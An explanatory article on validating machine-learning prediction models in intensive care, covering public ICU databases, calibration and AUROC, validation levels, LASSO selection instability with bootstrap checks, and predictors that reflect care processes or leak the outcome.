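# Validating machine-learning predictors before bedside use in intensive care

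## What is a bedside prediction model in intensive care, and how far do most of them get?

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Staff monitor each patient almost continuously and use machines and drugs to take over work the body can no longer do, such as breathing or maintaining blood pressure. A bedside prediction model is a computer program that uses data from this care to calculate the probability of a defined event within a defined time, such as death before discharge or sepsis (organ failure triggered by an infection) within the next few hours.

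Some of these models are short formulas that a doctor could work out by hand. Others use machine learning, in which software learns the link between data and outcome from the records of past patients, often thousands of them. Researchers publish hundreds of such models a year, and very few reach a ward. Before one does, somebody has to validate it, which means finding out whether its predictions are right, for which patients, and whether acting on them does any good.

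### From monitor signals to an alert

*The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes what an ICU records. Bedside monitors measure heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation every minute, and the database keeps the median of each five minutes. It has heart rates for 96% of patients, with an average of 759 values each, covering about 63 hours. Continuous blood pressure readings require a catheter in an artery, and only 23% of patients have them; the rest mostly have cuff measurements taken at irregular times. Nurses chart their observations roughly every hour. The database also includes 158 kinds of laboratory test result, infusion rates for sedatives, insulin and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), ventilator settings, fluid intake, urine output, and diagnoses that clinicians pick from menus. A nurse confirms the charted values,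 but nobody verifies the monitor values before they enter the archive.

Van de Sande, van Genderen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Moving from bytes to bedside* that one patient on a ventilator can have more than two hundred variables. No doctor can weigh all of them continuously, which is much of the reason for using a model.

To build one, the developers first fix the event and the time window. They then boil the raw record down to predictors (also called features), the variables from which the model estimates the risk: the patient's age, say, the latest lactate (a blood marker that rises when tissues run short of oxygen) and the lowest blood pressure of the past six hours. In a logistic regression, the most common kind of model in this field, each predictor x has a weight b. The model adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a probability:

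s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …  
risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Regression software chooses the weights that best fit data from past patients. APACHE IV, a long-established severity score, was built this way. It uses physiology, chronic illness, treatments and admission diagnosis from the first 24 hours to estimate the probability of death. Hospitals use these estimates to compare their results with one another, not to raise alarms. LASSO is a variant of regression that keeps only a short list of predictors. A neural network replaces the single weighted sum used in regression with many layers of learned calculations, whose individual parameters have no direct clinical meaning.

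A bedside model repeats its calculation as new data come in and raises an alert when the risk crosses a threshold. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain that a clinician who acts at a risk of t accepts up to (1 − t)/t needless actions for every useful one. This means up to nine false alarms per true alarm at a threshold of 10%, and up to three for every two at 40%. They argue that the threshold should come from medical judgement about harm. Searching for the statistically best cut-off usually means treating a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which they almost never are in medicine.

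### Association, prediction and benefit

Papers on ICU data use the word "predictor" for claims of different strength. The weakest is association, meaning that across a group of patients, high values of some variable go together with more deaths. Prediction means that a model can estimate the risk of an individual patient whose data were not used to develop it. Benefit means that patients do better when staff have the prediction and act on it.

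Association is the easiest of these to establish. Kallout, Lamer and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, reviewed 1,307 studies based on open ICU databases and published up to August 2022. Of these, 713 looked for associations. A typical example, *Association of preoperative albumin-corrected anion gap with 28-day mortality*, relates a single blood measure to death after heart surgery. The result was statistically significant in 84% of the association studies, but with thousands of patients (the median across all the studies was 4,282), even a modest effect passes that test. The typical harmful factor multiplied the odds or the hazard of the outcome by 1.63. If that figure is treated as an odds ratio, a patient's risk of death goes from 10% to about 15%, so even though the factor may be real, about 85 of 100 such patients who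 have it will survive.

The other 594 studies built prediction models, 40% of them with neural networks and 13% with LASSO or a close relative. Even a good prediction helps patients only if staff act differently because of it and the change improves care. According to *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management* (2025), some studies report that sepsis prediction tools improve outcomes less in the ICU than on ordinary wards and in emergency departments. This is probably a ceiling effect, because ICU nurses and doctors already watch patients closely and an accurate alarm may tell them little. Van Calster and colleagues state that statistical performance, however good, does not show that a model should guide decisions.

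### Measuring a prediction

Suppose a model runs on 100 patients, of whom 10 go on to have the event, and raises an alarm for 20.

| | Event follows | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| No alarm | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event for whom the model raised an alarm (8 of 10, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the event for whom it raised none (78 of 90, or 87%). Positive predictive value is the share of alarms followed by the event (8 of 20, or 40%), and it is the measure that matters to a nurse responding to an alarm. It depends heavily on how common the event is. In a unit where only 5 patients in 100 have the event, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 4 true alarms and nearly 13 false ones, reducing the positive predictive value to 24%.

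All of these figures are calculated at one threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the event than to a randomly chosen patient without it. The table contains 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the model ranks 765 of them correctly. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median AUROC was 0.84 in the prediction studies that Kallout and colleagues reviewed, and 0.73 for the older severity scores that some of those studies used for comparison.

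The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can hide serious errors in the predicted risks. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change the AUROC, although a patient with a true risk of 60% would be shown as 0.6% and nobody would act. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, would reveal this error. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about one in five should have the event. If the predicted risks of the 100 patients above added up to 20 events, the model would be overstating risk twofold on average.

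A model's predictions can also be right on average but too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, describe this pattern as the typical result of overfitting, in which a model fits accidental quirks of its development data. Calibration matters at least as much as the AUROC to anyone who acts at a fixed threshold. Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, compared 34 systematic reviews of ICU models and found that AUROCs for prognosis ranged from 0.54 to 0.99 and that calibration and clinical usefulness were rarely addressed.

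### Kinds of validation

All of these measures depend on which patients are used to calculate them, and they overstate a model's performance when the same patients were used to develop it. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with data from a trial of 20,207 injured patients, building models of death within 28 days from 14 predictors, 10 of which were pure noise. The AUROC was 0.815 with all the data, but models developed and tested on the same small samples scored anywhere from 0.7 to just under 1.

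Internal validation corrects for this using the same source of patients. In cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into groups, build the model on all but one group, test it on the group left out, and repeat until each group has been left out once. In bootstrapping, they draw many random samples from the data, rebuild the model in each, measure how much better it performs there than on the original data, and subtract that difference from the model's original performance estimate. Many papers instead split the patients once at random into two parts and present the second as independent. Collins and colleagues advise against this because it wastes data and both parts come from the same source.

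Temporal validation tests a finished model on patients from a different period, usually a later one, at the same hospital. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (2022) classes it as a weak form of validation, which makes sense because the laboratory, the monitors and the staff's habits may hardly have changed. External validation tests the unchanged model on patients from a hospital that did not supply its development data, and models often do worse there. Van de Sande and colleagues, like many others, also count testing on a later period as external, so a validation described as external may not have involved a second hospital.

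In prospective validation, the developers fix the model and write down their plan before the test patients arrive. The study is a silent trial if the model runs on live data but treating staff cannot see its output. An impact trial compares the outcomes of patients cared for with and without the model's output, ideally assigned at random.

Validating a model does not settle its performance once and for all. Collins and colleagues call the word "validated" "arguably misleading" because it sounds like a seal of approval, while performance varies from place to place and year to year. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) presents the same view.

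### The data most models come from

Few research groups have their own ICU records from many hospitals, so researchers turn to public ones. The best known is MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *MIMIC-IV*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) describe version 3.1, which covers 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 patients between 2008 and 2022. They deliberately left the data uncleaned so that it resembles real hospital records, and implausible values remain. To protect privacy, they also shifted each patient's dates at random and gave only a three-year band for the true year, so MIMIC allows only a coarse test on later patients.

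The eICU database, which Pollard and colleagues describe, covers more hospitals than MIMIC but a shorter period. It holds 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The data come from a service run by the equipment maker Philips, in which remote staff help to monitor ICU patients. The Boston hospital does not take part in that service, so the two datasets are independent, and a team can develop a model in MIMIC and test it in eICU without collecting new data. However, 27% of eICU hospitals have no records of drug infusions and 89% have none of microbiology, so a model that needs those inputs cannot run on their patients. A test in eICU also doesn't show how a model would perform at hospitals outside the United States. Datasets from other countries exist, including the Brazilian *Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care Brazil (MIMIC-BR)*, which Steil, Brandão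 Lima Vanhoz and colleagues released in May 2026.

### How far the published models get

Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025) made the widest count of ICU models in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*. They searched five databases for studies published between 28 July 2020 and 10 June 2024 and included 1,263 studies in adults. Of the 1,215 that developed a model, 46% used MIMIC, a database of patients from one hospital in Boston, 37% used records from the study team's own hospital, and 6% used eICU.

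They graded each study on a nine-step technology readiness scale. NASA introduced the scale to judge how close a technology was to flight, and Fleuren, Thoral and colleagues (2020) adapted it to the ICU in *Machine learning in intensive care medicine*.

| Level | What the study did | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Named a problem, proposed a solution, built a prototype | 936 (74%) |
| 5 | Validated the model outside its development setting | 302 (24%) |
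| 6 | Ran it in real time, hidden from staff | 5 |
| 7 | Tested whether it fits into the workflow | 5 |
| 8 | Tested its effect in patients | 15 |
| 9 | Evaluated it as part of routine care | 0 |

Levels 6 to 8 contain 25 studies, or 2% of the total, and that overstates how far bedside predictors get, because 13 of the 25 analysed images or video. Of the 396 studies that aimed to predict complications, five reached these levels. None of the 25 predicted death, although death was the most common target at the lower levels. This may be because a doctor cannot work out what to do next from a probability of dying.

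Berkhout and colleagues assessed 1,103 development studies with PROBAST, a checklist for design faults that can make a prediction model look better than it is. They rated 581 of them (53%) at high risk of bias, mostly because of how the researchers had done the analysis. In an earlier review of 494 studies up to July 2020, van de Sande and colleagues had put the figure at 81%. The drop is not good evidence that studies improved, because the share at low risk went from 12% to 11%, while the share whose methods the reviewers could not judge from the paper rose from 7% to 37%. External validation became more common, rising from 14% of studies in 2020 to 34% in 2024, but the share that went beyond it rose only from 1% to 3%.

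Berkhout and colleagues counted papers and did not follow individual models from one level to the next. Their count also misses products whose makers published little. Freyer, Buch and colleagues (2026), in *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, found 36 AI devices for ICUs on the US and EU markets, 13 of them for prediction, including the Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns of low blood pressure. They add that a device can be on sale without proof that it helps. ICUs may therefore be using such tools even though Berkhout and colleagues found none at level 9. Berkhout and colleagues' search also ended in June 2024, and newer work could have changed the result, but Żerdziński and colleagues, who searched in December 2025, found signs of use beyond offline testing in only 5 of their 34 reviews.

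The checks usually come in order of increasing cost and risk. Developers begin with internal validation, when they can also check whether the same predictors recur in resampled data and whether clinicians find them plausible. External validation at other hospitals follows, then a silent trial on live patients, then an impact trial. Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use.

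## What does it mean when LASSO selects a predictor?

LASSO is a common way to turn a long list of ICU measurements into a short one. *Development and validation of a prediction model for in-hospital mortality*, a 2026 study of ICU patients with cirrhosis and sepsis, used it to reduce the candidates to 13 predictors of death, including age, lactate, urine output and vasopressor use. The researchers then built a nomogram, a printed scale on which a clinician adds up points and reads off a risk. LASSO finds a small set of variables that together predict the outcome well in one dataset, and there may be many such sets. The list therefore can't establish that these 13 variables matter in the disease and the rest don't, though many readers will take it that way.

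### How the penalty produces zeros

Ordinary regression software picks the weights that make the prediction error as small as possible. LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) adds a charge for the weights themselves. For n patients with outcome y and predictors x₁, x₂ and so on, it minimises

(1/2n) Σ (y − b₁x₁ − b₂x₂ − …)² + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + …)

The first part is half the mean squared error, and λ (lambda) is the penalty per unit of weight. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the negative log-likelihood of logistic regression replaces the squared error and the penalty stays the same. Analysts first standardise the predictors to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Otherwise the penalty on a variable would depend on whether the laboratory reports it in milligrams or millimoles.

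A single predictor whose correlation with a standardised outcome is r shows why LASSO sets some weights to exactly zero. Raising the predictor's weight b reduces the error by r − b per unit of weight, so the reduction shrinks as b grows, while the penalty always rises by λ per unit. LASSO therefore raises b until r − b equals λ, which gives b = r − λ. If r is smaller than λ, even the first increase in b would add more penalty than it removes error, so the weight stays at exactly zero. (For negative correlations the same holds with the signs reversed.) Ridge regression, a related method, penalises the squares of the weights instead. The penalty on a tiny weight is then close to zero, so every predictor keeps a little weight and none drops out.

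### A worked example with lactate and base deficit

Base deficit measures how much acid has built up in the blood. Lactate and base deficit both rise in shock, so they often carry much the same information. Suppose their correlation is 0.9, lactate correlates with some outcome at 0.50 and base deficit at 0.46, and the LASSO penalty is 0.2.

Lactate enters the model first, with a weight equal to its correlation with the outcome minus the penalty, 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. Base deficit has a correlation of 0.46 with the outcome and 0.9 with lactate, so the correlation left after accounting for lactate is 0.46 − 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.19. This is just under the penalty of 0.20, so base deficit gets a weight of zero. If the two predictors' correlations with the outcome were swapped, as they might be in another sample of patients, base deficit would get a weight of 0.30 and lactate would get zero.

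| Correlation with outcome (lactate / base deficit) | Weights with no penalty | Weights with penalty 0.05 | Weights with penalty 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.46 | 0.45 / 0.05 | 0.43 / 0.03 | 0.30 / 0 |
| 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0 / 0.30 |

Chance alone could easily change two correlations by 0.04. If the true correlations are 0.50 for lactate and 0.46 for base deficit, base deficit will still have the higher correlation in roughly one in seven samples of 100 patients. The column without a penalty shows that ordinary regression also divides credit between the two unreliably. LASSO turns that uncertain division into a decision to keep or drop each predictor.

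A zero coefficient for base deficit therefore means that base deficit improves the fit too little to offset its penalty once lactate is in the model. It doesn't show that base deficit is irrelevant, because in the first row of the table it predicts the outcome almost as well as lactate does.

The same caution applies to real lists. *Enhanced predictive accuracy of mortality in VLBW infants with late-onset sepsis* used LASSO at three time points in very small premature babies. At the start, LASSO kept a severity score and a measure of oxygenation. At six hours it added lactate, blood pH (another measure of acid) and bleeding in the lungs, and at twelve hours only lactate remained of these three. The lists may differ because the babies' condition changes over twelve hours, but the absence of pH from the last list doesn't show that it had stopped mattering.

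### How analysts set the penalty

The 0.2 in the example was arbitrary. In practice, analysts usually set λ by cross-validation. The software tries a grid of penalties, often 100, and averages the error for each over the groups of patients left out in turn, usually ten. The "minimum" rule takes the penalty with the lowest average error. The "one standard error" rule takes the largest penalty whose average error is within one standard error of that minimum, on the reasoning that the two penalties are hard to distinguish from the data and a shorter list of predictors is simpler.

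The two rules can give very different lists. In *Risk factors for prolonged respiratory support in late preterm infants*, a 2026 study, LASSO started from 44 candidates. The minimum rule kept 29 of them and the one-standard-error rule kept 7, leaving out acid-base status and other variables that the researchers considered clinically relevant. They chose an intermediate penalty that kept about ten, because a longer nomogram is impractical at the bedside. That is a sensible reason to keep about ten variables, but it is unrelated to which variables affect the babies' breathing.

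Martin, Riley and colleagues (2021), in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, compared the rules on data from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston database, covering 28,859 ICU patients, of whom 3,316 died in hospital. The AUROC was 0.74 under both rules, but calibration was worse under the one-standard-error rule, which applies the heavier penalty. The calibration slope, which is ideally 1, was 0.99 under the minimum rule and 1.21 under the one-standard-error rule. In a random subset of 2,590 patients, the smallest sample that a standard formula allows for this problem, the slope was 0.98 under the minimum rule and 1.40 under the one-standard-error rule. A slope above 1 means that the predicted risks are too close to the average, too low for the sickest patients and too high for the least sick.

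The selection also depends on chance. Cross-validation assigns patients to the ten groups at random, so a second run may produce a different penalty and a different list of predictors. In simulations by Martin and colleagues, repeating the cross-validation 100 times and averaging the error made the penalty less variable.

### How often the same list comes back

Selection stability is how consistently a method selects the same predictors when the data change. The simplest measure is the selection frequency, the share of repeated analyses in which a predictor has a non-zero weight. To compare whole lists, researchers often use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of predictors that two lists share by the number that appear in either. For example, two lists (age, heart rate, lactate) and (age, heart rate, base deficit) share two of four predictors, so their index is 0.5.

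Long lists overlap by accident, and a third measure corrects for this:

Φ = 1 − (average of s²) / [(k/K)(1 − k/K)]

K is the number of candidates, k is the average length of the lists, and s² is the variance of each candidate's selection, coded 1 if it is on a list and 0 if not. If the lists are identical, no candidate's selection varies and Φ is 1. If they overlap no more than random draws would, Φ is about 0.

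Markus, Rijnbeek and Reps (2022), in *Why predicting risk can’t identify ‘risk factors’*, used Φ in the largest test of this kind. They built 457 LASSO models for nine outcomes, such as stroke and heart attack, in seven databases from the United States, Germany and Japan. For each outcome they varied the database and the definitions of the patients and the outcome, which gave them around 50 models meant to predict the same outcome. Φ was at most 0.18 for the full lists of selected predictors and at most 0.44 for the 10 or 25 predictors with the largest weights.

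The direction of the weights was not reliable either. Markus and colleagues looked at variables that appeared in at least three models of the same outcome. Depending on the outcome, only 27% to 54% of these variables kept the same sign in every model. The rest raised the predicted risk in some models and lowered it in others. This can happen without any error in the data, because a regression weight describes what a variable adds to the other variables in the model, and those differ from model to model.

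The data came from insurance claims and general health records, not ICUs. The candidates were tens of thousands of diagnosis and prescription codes, whereas an ICU model usually has a few dozen candidates. Most of the disagreement came from switching databases. For stroke and heart attack, the top ten stayed quite similar when the researchers changed only the definitions within one database. So 0.18 is probably too pessimistic for resampling within a single ICU, but it may be realistic for comparing lists from different hospitals. Selection was more stable for outcomes with more events.

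*Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz, 2026) examines selection within one dataset of 144 breast cancer patients, 48 of whom had died or developed metastases. LASSO selected four of 70 candidate genes. The researchers then simulated 500 new datasets from the fitted model and repeated the selection in each with the same penalty. LASSO selected the same four genes together in only 3 of the 500 datasets (0.6%). It selected one of the four, PRC1, in 78.4% of the datasets and the least stable in 48.6%. When the researchers also chose a new penalty for each dataset, LASSO never selected the original set of genes.

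Some of this was substitution, as with lactate and base deficit, because several of the genes that came in correlated strongly with the ones that dropped out. The dataset is also tiny by ICU standards, so the 0.6% can't be assumed to hold for a model built on 28,000 patients. Schemet and colleagues also simulated data with 10 to 50 candidate predictors, of which two to four were real. The minimum rule selected nearly all of the real ones, but it added an average of 5.9 that had no effect, and this number rose with the sample size. Cross-validation optimises prediction, which a few useless variables with small weights hardly harm. Whether LASSO selects a variable is therefore weak evidence of whether the variable matters.

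*Learning Credible Models* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from intensive care, although it did not use resampling. The researchers predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data on 4,000 ICU patients, keeping a quarter of them for testing. Most of the 130 candidate predictors came in threes, as the maximum, mean and minimum of the same measurement, so strong correlations were guaranteed. Plain LASSO reached an AUROC of 0.823. A modified penalty that favours, among correlated variables, those on a list supplied by experts (here age and the 15 variables of an established severity score) reached 0.815, which is practically the same.

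Yet the two models relied on very different variables. Wang and colleagues scored how well each model ranked the expert variables above the others by weight, with 1 for a perfect match. Plain LASSO scored 0.131 and the modified penalty scored 0.671. When they replaced the expert list with a random one, the AUROC was still 0.792.

### Repeating the selection to check a list

Authors of a LASSO model can find out how fragile their list is before they publish it, and it costs only computing time. The main tool is the bootstrap. Riley and Collins (2022), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, give a recipe for checking predictions, and it takes one extra step to check the list as well:

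1. Draw patients at random from the original data, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the old one.
2. Repeat the entire development in this sample, including the cross-validation that sets the penalty.
3. Record which predictors have a non-zero weight and whether it is positive or negative.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every patient in the original data, and store the results.
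5. Do all of this at least 200 times.

Some studies take shortcuts at the second step. In *Clinical and Laboratory Prediction of Histopathologically Complicated Acute Appendicitis* (2026), the researchers kept the penalty fixed in all the bootstrap samples. LASSO selected heart rate in 99.5% of them and C-reactive protein, a standard blood marker of inflammation, in only 34%. The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the predictors by importance, because the penalty was fixed and several predictors were correlated. In *Socio-ecological factors of health literacy and physical activity* (2026), a survey analysis from outside acute medicine, the researchers set the penalty afresh in each of 1,000 samples. They called a variable stable if LASSO selected it in at least 70% of the samples and its coefficient had the same sign in at least 90% of those. These cut-offs are conventions,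 but readers can apply their own if a paper reports both percentages for every candidate, including those that missed the final list.

ICU researchers have used rougher versions of the idea. *An Interpretable Intensive Care Unit Mortality Risk Calculator* (2021) discarded any variable whose weight was zero more than half of the time, which removed 11 variables. A frequency cutoff can remove both of two interchangeable variables. If LASSO selects lactate in 45% of the samples and base deficit in the other 55%, a 70% selection threshold removes both, although LASSO selected one or the other in every sample. It is therefore worth reporting how often LASSO selects at least one member of a correlated group.

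#### Prediction instability plots

The risks stored in step 4 show whether the instability matters to patients. Riley and Collins plot each patient's risk from the original model on the horizontal axis and their risks from all the bootstrap models on the vertical axis. If the model is stable, the points lie close to the diagonal. They also calculate the average absolute difference between the original and the bootstrap predictions.

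Their examples come from a trial in 40,830 heart attack patients, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. An ordinary regression with seven predictors, built on all the patients, was very stable, with an average difference between original and bootstrap risks of 0.0027, or about a quarter of a percentage point. They then built a LASSO model on 752 patients with 53 deaths, the recommended minimum for seven predictors. The average difference rose to 0.019, and patients with an original risk of 40% had bootstrap risks from about 20% to 60%. When 20 noise variables were added to the candidates, patients with an original risk of 20% had bootstrap risks from about 5% to 50%. LASSO did better there than a regression that kept all 27 variables, but it didn't make up for the small sample. Matijevic and Yau (2026) found in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability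 in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* that neural networks can be unstable in the same way.

#### Stability selection and elastic net

Some methods build the resampling into the selection. In stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, the software draws many random halves of the data and runs LASSO on each over a range of penalties. It keeps the variables whose selection frequency exceeds a threshold π at some penalty. *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (2021) gives the attraction of the method, a limit on the expected number of false selections:

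q² / [(2π − 1) × p]

where p is the number of candidates and q the average number that LASSO selects. With 100 candidates, 10 selected on average and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 100 / (0.8 × 100) = 1.25 false selections. The guarantee depends on assumptions that are hard to check in hospital data.

Correlated predictors cause trouble here too. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) recounts a 2022 proof by Faletto and Bien about two highly correlated, equally important variables and a third that matters less. As the sample grows, the selection frequency of each of the first two tends to 50% and that of the third to 100%. Any threshold above 50% then keeps the least important variable and discards the other two. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) calls this "vote splitting". *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) treats groups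 of correlated variables together, which works if the groups are right. In *A Stable Lasso*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025) instead give each variable its own penalty, based on a ranking of predictive power that accounts for correlation.

Elastic net is simpler and more widely available. It mixes the absolute-value penalty of LASSO with the squared penalty of ridge regression, and the squared part is smaller when weight is spread over two similar variables than when it is all on one. In the worked example, an equal mix with a total penalty of 0.2 gives lactate a weight of 0.29 and base deficit a weight of 0.09. If the correlations swap, the weights swap too, but both variables are still selected.

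Elastic net is not a general solution to LASSO's selection problems. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) tested four ways of choosing diagnosis codes to predict opioid use disorder. Elastic net was the least stable, with an average Jaccard index of 0.69 between its top 100 codes in different bootstrap samples, compared with 0.77 to 0.98 for the other methods. LASSO was not one of the four. In Wang and colleagues' ICU data, elastic net matched the experts' variables only slightly better than LASSO did (0.153 compared with 0.131).

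### Why the usual confidence intervals are too narrow

Many papers put the variables that LASSO selected into an ordinary regression on the same patients and report odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals. The formula behind those intervals is valid only if the researchers fixed the list of variables before they saw the data. It accounts for how much the weight of lactate, for example, would vary if they refitted the same model to new patients. But with new patients, LASSO might have dropped lactate, or also selected base deficit and so changed lactate's weight, and the formula ignores this variation. The estimates for selected variables also tend to be too large, because LASSO is more likely to select a variable when chance has inflated its association with the outcome.

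In simulations by Schemet and colleagues, conventional intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time did so 68% of the time, averaged over 32 settings. When the researchers repeated the LASSO selection inside every bootstrap sample, and counted the weight as zero whenever the variable dropped out, the figure rose to 87%, or 89% if they also reset the penalty each time. These intervals were wider than the conventional ones by about a quarter and two fifths respectively. No theorem guarantees the result yet, and some settings did worse than the average.

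In the breast cancer data, this changed the reading of two of the four genes. For IGFBP5.1, the conventional interval for the hazard ratio was 1.13–1.68, which looks like a real effect. Re-selecting the predictors and choosing a new penalty each time widened the interval to 0.88–2.14, which includes 1 (no effect). For ZNF533, the interval widened from 0.57–0.99 to 0.50–1.11, which also includes 1. PRC1, the gene re-selected most often, kept an interval above 1.

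Adjusting the confidence interval formula for LASSO selection is harder than resampling. In the simulation study *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020), intervals adjusted this way were sometimes so erratic that they did not contain their own estimates. The problem was much smaller with adaptive LASSO, a variant that penalises weak predictors more heavily.

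Published ICU models often contain confidence intervals that would include no effect if they accounted for variable selection. In the study of premature babies with sepsis, the odds ratio for bleeding in the lungs was 4.61, with an interval from 1.01 to 21.10. The researchers selected this variable with LASSO and then kept it because its p-value was below 0.05, using the same babies for both steps. Even a slightly wider interval would include 1.

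### When an unstable list is good enough

A list of predictors that changes from sample to sample may be harmless if the model only has to predict. If lactate and base deficit carry the same information, for example, the model can use either one. There is good evidence for this. The two ICU models of Wang and colleagues had nearly the same AUROC. Markus and colleagues found that their models ranked patients only slightly less well in other databases, despite the differences in selected predictors.

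*Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm, trained on MIMIC-III, that returns many different short scores that are about equally accurate, so clinicians can pick the one whose inputs they trust and routinely measure. In the eICU data, from other hospitals, these scores did about as well as APACHE IV with at most a third of the parameters.

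The reply holds when clinicians use only the final risk and that risk is stable. Similar AUROCs are not enough to show that it is stable. In the 752-patient LASSO model of Riley and Collins, the AUROC of the bootstrap models stayed between about 0.74 and 0.79, while some patients' predicted risks varied by a factor of three. In the worked example, the lactate and base deficit models agree about most patients. But a patient whose lactate is two standard deviations above average, and whose base deficit is only one above, scores 0.60 on the first model and 0.30 on the second. If both variables are normally distributed, about one patient in 40 has a gap at least that large. The instability plot is therefore the most important check for a model meant only to predict.

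The reply fails if someone uses the list of selected variables for anything else, such as deciding which blood test to stop ordering, which variable to treat, or what to study next. Those decisions depend on the particular variable, and LASSO might have selected a different one in another sample. Resampling also can't show what a selected variable represents clinically.

A model built with LASSO can also fail when it is used in another hospital. Large volumes of saline raise the base deficit without raising lactate, so the two measurements agree less often in a unit that gives a lot of saline. A model that happened to keep base deficit will tend to overstate the risk there, unlike one that kept lactate. Bootstrapping cannot detect this because every sample comes from the original hospital.

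## Do the selected predictors reflect the patient's physiology or the care given?

Every value in an ICU record exists because somebody measured, ordered, charted or treated something. A predictor selected in every bootstrap sample can therefore still reflect the staff's behaviour more than the patient's condition. This is clearest for care-process variables, which record what staff did or suspected. They often predict very well, but they can mislead a clinician who interprets the prediction as information about the patient's physiology.

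### Tests that staff chose to order

Suppose doctors at one hospital measure lactate only in the 200 of every 1,000 patients who worry them. Of those 200, 40 die, compared with 24 of the other 800. A model whose only predictor is "lactate measured" will give the first group a risk of 20% and the second 3%, whatever the lactate values were, and these risks will be correct at that hospital. At a second hospital with similar patients, every patient has lactate measured on admission, so the model gives everyone a risk of 20%, while the true average is 6.4%.

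Missing data carry the same kind of information, because staff often don't measure a value when they see no reason to. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, modelled death among 14,199 patients with pneumonia. One predictor was blood urea nitrogen, which rises when the kidneys fail or the gut bleeds. Most patients had a zero recorded because staff didn't measure it or assumed it was normal, and the model lowered their predicted risk. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the model had no data on normal heart rates.

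The meaning of a missing value depends on the ward. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) used records from the University Hospital Münster, where a missing coma score usually means a normal one, so they filled in missing scores as normal. That would be a mistake on a ward where nurses skip the score when they are busy.

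### Predictors that contain the outcome

Outcome leakage occurs when a predictor holds information that exists only because the event has already happened or staff have already recognised it. Antibiotic orders in a sepsis model are the standard example. Hospital records do not show when an infection starts, so researchers usually infer the time from an antibiotic order and a culture taken at about the same time, together with worsening organ function. A model that uses antibiotic orders as a predictor therefore has part of the definition of sepsis among its inputs. Its AUROC will look excellent, but many of its alarms will come after the doctor has started treatment.

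The outcome a model predicts can also reflect the care given. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, set out to predict when a child in intensive care could safely come off the ventilator. Their data covered 1,436 intubations (placements of a breathing tube) at two children's hospitals. They predicted each child's status 12 hours ahead so that the model could not rely on staff turning down the ventilator just before removing the tube. But they grouped children whom nobody had tried to extubate with those whose extubation failed. They acknowledge that the model therefore mainly predicted when clinicians chose to extubate. That choice varies. In a study they cite, physicians extubated only 66% of the children who passed a breathing test, and the most common reason for waiting was the physician's preference.

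A predictor can also be part of the outcome's definition. Under the usual definition, a patient has acute kidney injury if creatinine, a waste product in the blood, rises by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours. A patient whose creatinine has risen from 1.0 to 1.25 since yesterday needs a further rise of only 0.05 by tomorrow to meet that definition. A model that includes creatinine will correctly predict many such cases by something close to arithmetic, but a doctor who reads the laboratory results could make the same predictions.

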